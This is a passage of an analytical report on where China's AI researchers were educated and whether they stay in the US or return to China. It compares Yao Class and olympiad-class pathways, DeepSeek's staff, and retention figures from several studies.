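Two people would be under 1% of Hoover's 223 authors, though there may well be more. The other Tsinghua links that can be documented are through graduate school. Shao came to Tsinghua for his doctorate, and a Tsinghua computer science laboratory lists Kezhao Huang as a 2025 doctoral graduate who went to DeepSeek. Chenggang Zhao, a member of Hoover's Key Team, completed a master's degree in 2024 with a professor at IIIS, which is Yao's institute but not the same as the Yao Class.

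The professor's student list, Tsinghua University's *Current Students*, suggests why DeepSeek might find graduate students easier to hire. Of the 11 students who left the group with a bachelor's degree between 2023 and 2026, eight went to universities abroad. All nine master's and doctoral graduates with a listed destination joined companies, including Huawei, ByteDance and Moonshot. The list covers only one research group, whose undergraduates may not all have been in the Yao Class, but most of the class of 2019 also went abroad.

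愛傳媒 and Huxiu's *实习生日薪5500元，清华姚班凭什么成为AI 圈的“硬通货”* (2026) both list Yang Zhilin as a Yao Class alumnus, but he was in the computer science department, as ifeng correctly reports. He may have later worked at IIIS, which could explain the confusion. A Tsinghua staff page for an IIIS assistant professor working on large-scale pretraining has the user name "yangzl".

Huxiu also reports that about 44.6% of Yao Class alumni had stayed in China to study or work as of 2024. Western analysts lack such a retention figure, but Huxiu does not say where it comes from. The article also gets the best-known name wrong, which makes it a poor source for the number. Both articles responded to a screenshot of a DeepSeek internship offer to a Yao Class student at 5,500 yuan a day. 愛傳媒 puts the usual rate at 500 to 1,000 yuan. DeepSeek has not confirmed the offer.

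### Did the team come from genius classes?

The Financial Times reported that almost all of a DeepSeek team of more than 100 people came from genius classes. The claim appears in its account of Wang Zihan, who joined DeepSeek as an intern in 2024 at 21 and worked on V2. It is not a direct quotation, and the article cites no staff list or survey to support it.

The team size is about right, since the V2 paper lists 105 people under research and engineering. The article's claim that almost everyone had won a medal in at least one of the big international science competitions is less convincing. China sent 23 contestants to the olympiads in 2025, including those in biology and chemistry, so a hundred medallists would equal more than four years of complete national teams, all working at one company. Wang probably meant national competitions, which award many more prizes.

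According to the article, Wang's teammates came mostly from Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities. These three universities can account for at most 47 of the 211 authors in Hoover's data. In Allen's small sample, the three awarded five of the 18 first degrees but 14 of the 23 graduate degrees, so the article's description may hold for graduate school. It is a weaker guide to where the team members were studying at 18, and weaker still for where they were at 16.

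The claim about genius classes could still be true, because nobody has published where DeepSeek's staff went to high school. It may even be roughly true, but it would not explain much. The Financial Times puts the intake at about 100,000 teenagers a year, or a million in a decade, and many of China's strongest science students must be among them. According to the article, people from these classes also founded ByteDance and Meituan and built Alibaba's models. DeepSeek shares this background with most of its Chinese competitors, so the classes cannot be what set it apart from them.

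### The objection to the "pipeline"

Only about 3% of genius-class pupils win direct admission to a university, according to the Financial Times. The rest return to the ordinary route with a year left to prepare for the gaokao. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* that foreigners who admire the system look at the winners and miss how much talent it wastes.

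Qian attended leading schools in Hangzhou. At least 400 pupils at Qian's high school entered olympiad training, fewer than 30 might reach the national stage, and fewer than five made a national team. Pupils missed more ordinary schoolwork the longer they lasted, so those who failed late were often the worst prepared for the gaokao. Qian compares the process to a staircase with a trap door at every step, and calls the method a "human sea attack", in which enough children start that a few exceptional ones remain after nearly everyone else has dropped out.

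The waste continues at university. Qian cites a 2021 study that found that science and engineering students at elite Chinese universities improved in critical thinking and academic skills over four years, while students elsewhere hardly improved or got worse. They had started well ahead of comparable students in India and Russia.

Much of the essay is about mental health. Qian saw a classmate from the olympiad team in the waiting room of a psychiatric clinic, and neither spoke. Teachers had expected the classmate to become a national champion. Other classmates harmed themselves or took long breaks from school. A teacher told Qian that the city now had one or two student suicides every semester. Qian also cites a 2025 study of 130 verified suicides among Chinese academics and scientists since the 1990s, which found that work or academic pressure was a factor in 53% of them.

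This evidence shows what the training can do to people, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The 130 cases include only those that became public, and Qian thinks schools and local officials hide many others. National figures show that the suicide rate among 15-to-24-year-olds rose between 2017 and 2021, to just over three per 100,000, but they cover all young people and so cannot isolate the effect of competition training.

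Zijing Wu, who attended a genius class in the same city, remembers it more kindly. Eight of the 50 pupils won direct admission, and about a third now hold senior positions at technology companies, but Wu doubts that the class was worth it for everyone. Qian criticizes the system but expects China to keep producing top researchers this way until its population shrinks drastically. The two disagree mostly about how hard the classes are on pupils. The careers of Yao Class graduates can't settle that, because the Yao Class admits pupils who got through such classes successfully.

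The Financial Times reported that China's education authorities tightened direct admission to Tsinghua and Peking universities at the end of 2025, limiting it to the top 10% of prize winners in the national competitions.

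## The dispute over who stays and who returns, 2025 to 2026

While reporters were asking how China had trained DeepSeek's engineers, analysts in Washington were asking whether Chinese researchers in the United States would soon return to China. Two published figures seem to conflict but can both be right, because they count different people. One study found that 87% of top Chinese researchers stayed in the United States over six years, while another found that the share of foreign-trained researchers who return to China more than doubled over the same period.

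### The hundred researchers of 2019

In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on the 100 China-educated researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

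These people had reasons to leave. Visa renewals were slow, Washington discussed banning Chinese students, and prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of Chinese university researchers said the American government had racially profiled them. Yet the group lost only about 2% of its members a year. For a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share who stayed runs from about 79% to 92%, so the result is consistent with the long-run stay rate of around 90% for Chinese doctoral students.

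The ten who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. A headcount treats one of the founders, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, the same as anyone else, even though many American startups now build on his company's Kimi models.

### Signs of change

The Economist analysed the 2025 NeurIPS conference and put the return rate at 28%, up from 12% in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* summarises other results from the same analysis. Half of the researchers came from China, up from 29% in 2019. Nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree were in China, more than double the earlier share, and about three-fifths had stayed there for further study. Tsinghua again ranked first among undergraduate universities, and nine of the top ten were Chinese.

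Most of that rise in retention came from people who never left. If 60 of 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees in 2025 stayed for graduate school and 28% of the other 40 returned, 71 would be in China, which is close to the reported figure. For 2019, MacroPolo's retention rate of 34% and a return rate of 12% imply that only about 25 in 100 had stayed for graduate school. If only the share who stayed had risen to its 2025 level, 65 would be in China, compared with 46 if only the return rate had risen. Sheehan and Zhuang suspected this pattern from the 2022 conference, warning that America was keeping the researchers it had while attracting a smaller share of the new ones.

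The Financial Times counted moves instead, and reported more than 30 returns from American companies within a year. The gap between that and Carnegie's ten in six years is smaller than it looks, because the ten came from a sample. MacroPolo probably sampled no more than one in six of the conference's authors, so the ten represent about 60 people, or ten a year. The newspaper's count also covers a later period, when the field was much larger. Thirty departures would be 10% of a workforce of 300 but 1% of a workforce of 3,000, and the newspaper didn't report the total.

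The share of new Chinese doctoral graduates who stay in the United States has also fallen, although the figures cover all of science and engineering. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. The latest figure is about 83%, so most still stay, but the share who leave has risen from under 10% to about 17%.

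Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at a recent NeurIPS to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed and 30% went back. One student's impression is weak evidence, but it concerns people finishing their doctorates now, whom Carnegie's study mostly leaves out.

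### Researchers with Chinese doctorates

The China Research Collective looked at 10,969 researchers by the year they finished their doctorates. All had Chinese affiliations, profiles on the peer-review site OpenReview and papers at at least one of three leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of those with a Chinese doctorate, 79% are now in China, according to China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*.

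This is a different group from The Economist's, which includes people who left after their first degree and people still studying. The 79% means that about one in five researchers with a Chinese doctorate works abroad. If The Economist's 60 stayers left at that rate, about 47 would remain, and adding the 11 returnees would give 58 or 59, well short of 70. Most likely, many of the 60 are still students and have not had the chance to leave. Some will leave after they graduate, so the 70% could fall.

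The Atlas counts 596 Chinese doctorates in a 2025 cohort of 1,480, or 40%, while The Economist reports that three-fifths continue their studies in China. Timing may explain part of the gap, because most people who finished in 2025 chose a graduate school around 2020, while The Economist's sample includes people who started later. This explanation is only a guess, because the Atlas infers graduation years from the profiles and does not explain how it handles incomplete profiles.

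It also reports that researchers who return tend to do so after seven to ten years. If that is right, Carnegie's six-year period may have been too short to show whether those who were finishing their doctorates in 2019 would return.

| Source | Who is in the count | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | China-educated NeurIPS authors already at US institutions | Followed from 2019 to 2025 | 87 of 100 still at US institutions, 10 at Chinese ones |
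| The Economist | Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who trained abroad | Snapshots in 2019 and 2025 | 12%, then 28%, back in China |
| The Economist, in City AM | All NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree | Snapshot in 2025 | Nearly 70% in China |
| Financial Times | Researchers who left US companies for China | Within one year | More than 30, out of an unknown total |
| China AI Atlas | Researchers with a Chinese doctorate and a recent conference paper | Snapshot across 27 graduation years | 79% in China |
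| Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions | Chinese nationals with US science and engineering doctorates | Five years after the degree | Over 90%, then about 83%, still in the US |

Carnegie's sample included only people who were in America in 2019, so it excluded anyone who had already returned to China. A 2025 snapshot includes those people, along with everyone who finished a doctorate and returned after 2019. The snapshot also depends on who publishes. A Chinese researcher who joins an American company and stops publishing drops out of a NeurIPS sample, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing stays in it. If American laboratories have become more secretive than Chinese ones, the measured return rate would rise even if nobody moved.

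### Two researchers named Shunyu Yao

The best-known recent returnee, Shunyu Yao, is a Yao Class graduate. He grew up in Hefei, won a silver medal in China's national programming olympiad and went to MIT on exchange, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). He graduated in 2019 and earned a doctorate at Princeton, where he worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. His ReAct method has a language model reason before it acts. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and helped launch its agent products Operator and Deep Research.

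Tencent named Yao chief AI scientist in December 2025 and put him in charge of its new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models. "It feels great to be back in China," he said in his first public appearance in the job (Yu, 2026). By July 2026 Tencent had hired another former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, for the language-model department, according to a company source quoted in Zheng's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (2026). In October Yao sat beside Tencent's chief executive when Guangdong's Communist Party secretary visited (ChinaTechNews, *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI*, 2026).

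His move would count as one return from an American company in a tally like the Financial Times's. Carnegie's sample probably does not include him, because he only started his doctorate in 2019. The 79% figure excludes him because his doctorate is American, and The Economist would have counted him only if he had a paper at NeurIPS 2025.

Tsinghua educated another AI researcher called Shunyu Yao at about the same time. Their names differ in the last character (姚顺雨 is at Tencent, 姚顺宇 at Google DeepMind) but sound identical, tones included. The Google researcher studied physics at Tsinghua, not computer science in the Yao Class. That researcher's personal website lists a Stanford doctorate, a short postdoc at Berkeley and a job at Anthropic before Google DeepMind.

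In autumn 2026 a rumour spread that the Google researcher was starting a $2 billion company to build AI that improves itself. On 3 November he denied it and said he still worked for Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *传姚顺宇筹备20亿美元RSI公司，本人回应来了* (2026). He had already said in October he had no plans to raise money in China. A database that merged the two men's records, as OpenAlex seems to have done with some of DeepSeek's authors, would show a single returnee instead of one researcher who returned and one who stayed.

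Other Yao Class graduates have stayed in America, including Lijie Chen, who works at OpenAI. When the company announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, 爱范儿's *OpenAI宣布攻克千禧年难题，清华姚班传奇陈立杰* (2026) put Chen's reaction in the headline and called Chen a legend of the class.

A list like this can't establish a return rate, because the figure depends on who is included. Shunyu Yao, Wu Yi and Hu Yuanming returned, while Lijie Chen and Chen Danqi of Princeton stayed, which gives a rate of 60%. Including two more professors at American universities would lower it to 43%. Press lists probably overstate returns, because the press reports a move from OpenAI to Tencent but not another year at Google.

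### Visas, security and schools

Sheehan and Zhuang want Washington to keep recruiting Chinese researchers. They recommend offering research grants, making visas more certain and making the US a place where foreign researchers want to build careers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that fewer Chinese doctoral students would mean fewer postdocs and professors later, a loss that might eventually be larger than the departures themselves.

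Supporters of restriction argue that America trains people who then work for its main rival. An opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a student publication, made this complaint with the words "we trained them". Under the first Trump administration, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, an anti-espionage campaign that led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party links or in critical fields, but that August President Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students.

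The worry has some basis, since researchers take home knowledge that no paper contains, as Lee pointed out, such as which questions are worth asking. But if the United States had turned away all 100 researchers in Carnegie's study, it would have lost 87 who still work there to deny China ten, and some of those ten would surely have done well in China anyway. Admitting them benefits America less at The Economist's 28% return rate, but 72 people still stay abroad for every 28 who go back. Restriction makes more sense if the few who return matter far more than the rest. Yang Zhilin's career is some evidence for that, but nobody has measured it across the whole group.

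Others put more weight on education at home. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the contest depends more on cultural and structural conditions than on chips or subsidies. It overstates its main example by describing DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, since Allen found two people with foreign doctorates. Sheehan and Zhuang also want more money for American high schools, alongside open visas. School funding is a sensible long-term policy but a slow one, because a pupil who starts high school in 2026 would finish a doctorate around 2039.

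### Does a return help China?

In a 2024 CSET paper, *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou argued that the return of talent to China may harm the United States less than people fear and may not be China's best option either. Their list of prominent returnees includes Andrew Yao, who gave up American citizenship in 2016.

Some analyses rely on studies of a Chinese programme that recruits young scientists from abroad. Scientists who accepted its offers were typically in the top 15% of their peers by publications, while those who refused were in the top 10%. Another study found that recruits published about 30% less after returning. China can also benefit from scientists who stay abroad, through joint appointments, visits and shared research. Before moving to Tsinghua in 2024, for example, the engineer Gao spent about 40 years overseas and trained more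 than 20 people who became leading figures in China.

Newer evidence weakens part of this. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions describes a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, which used publications in chemistry, physics and the life sciences from 2003 to 2022. Over that period, the likelihood of returning rose by about three percentage points for the stronger half of Chinese scientists in America relative to the weaker half. Chemistry accounted for almost all of that change. Scientists in China who worked with a returnee also improved on a citation-based measure, by about 8% in the first year and 15% three years later, a benefit that the returnee's own publication count doesn't measure.

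Neither study is about AI companies, where the CSET argument is probably weakest. A professor like Gao can publish with colleagues in China while working in America. An OpenAI employee has much less freedom to share unpublished methods with Tencent, so Tencent gains more if that person changes jobs. Hannas and colleagues recommend better pay and laboratories, faster citizenship for top scientists, an end to prosecutions for minor offences and clear rules on sharing technology. They don't conclude that Washington should let people go.

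### Limits on leaving China

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was limiting travel by AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. China had long applied such controls to researchers it considered sensitive and to executives of state-owned companies. The article argues that Australia and its partners should use better funding and careful security rules to compete for researchers, rather than copy these controls.

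The restrictions came too late to explain The Economist's figures for 2025. In later counts, a high retention rate may partly reflect people who wanted to leave and couldn't. The restrictions could also discourage researchers abroad from returning, since someone in California who takes a job at Alibaba may find it hard to leave China again.
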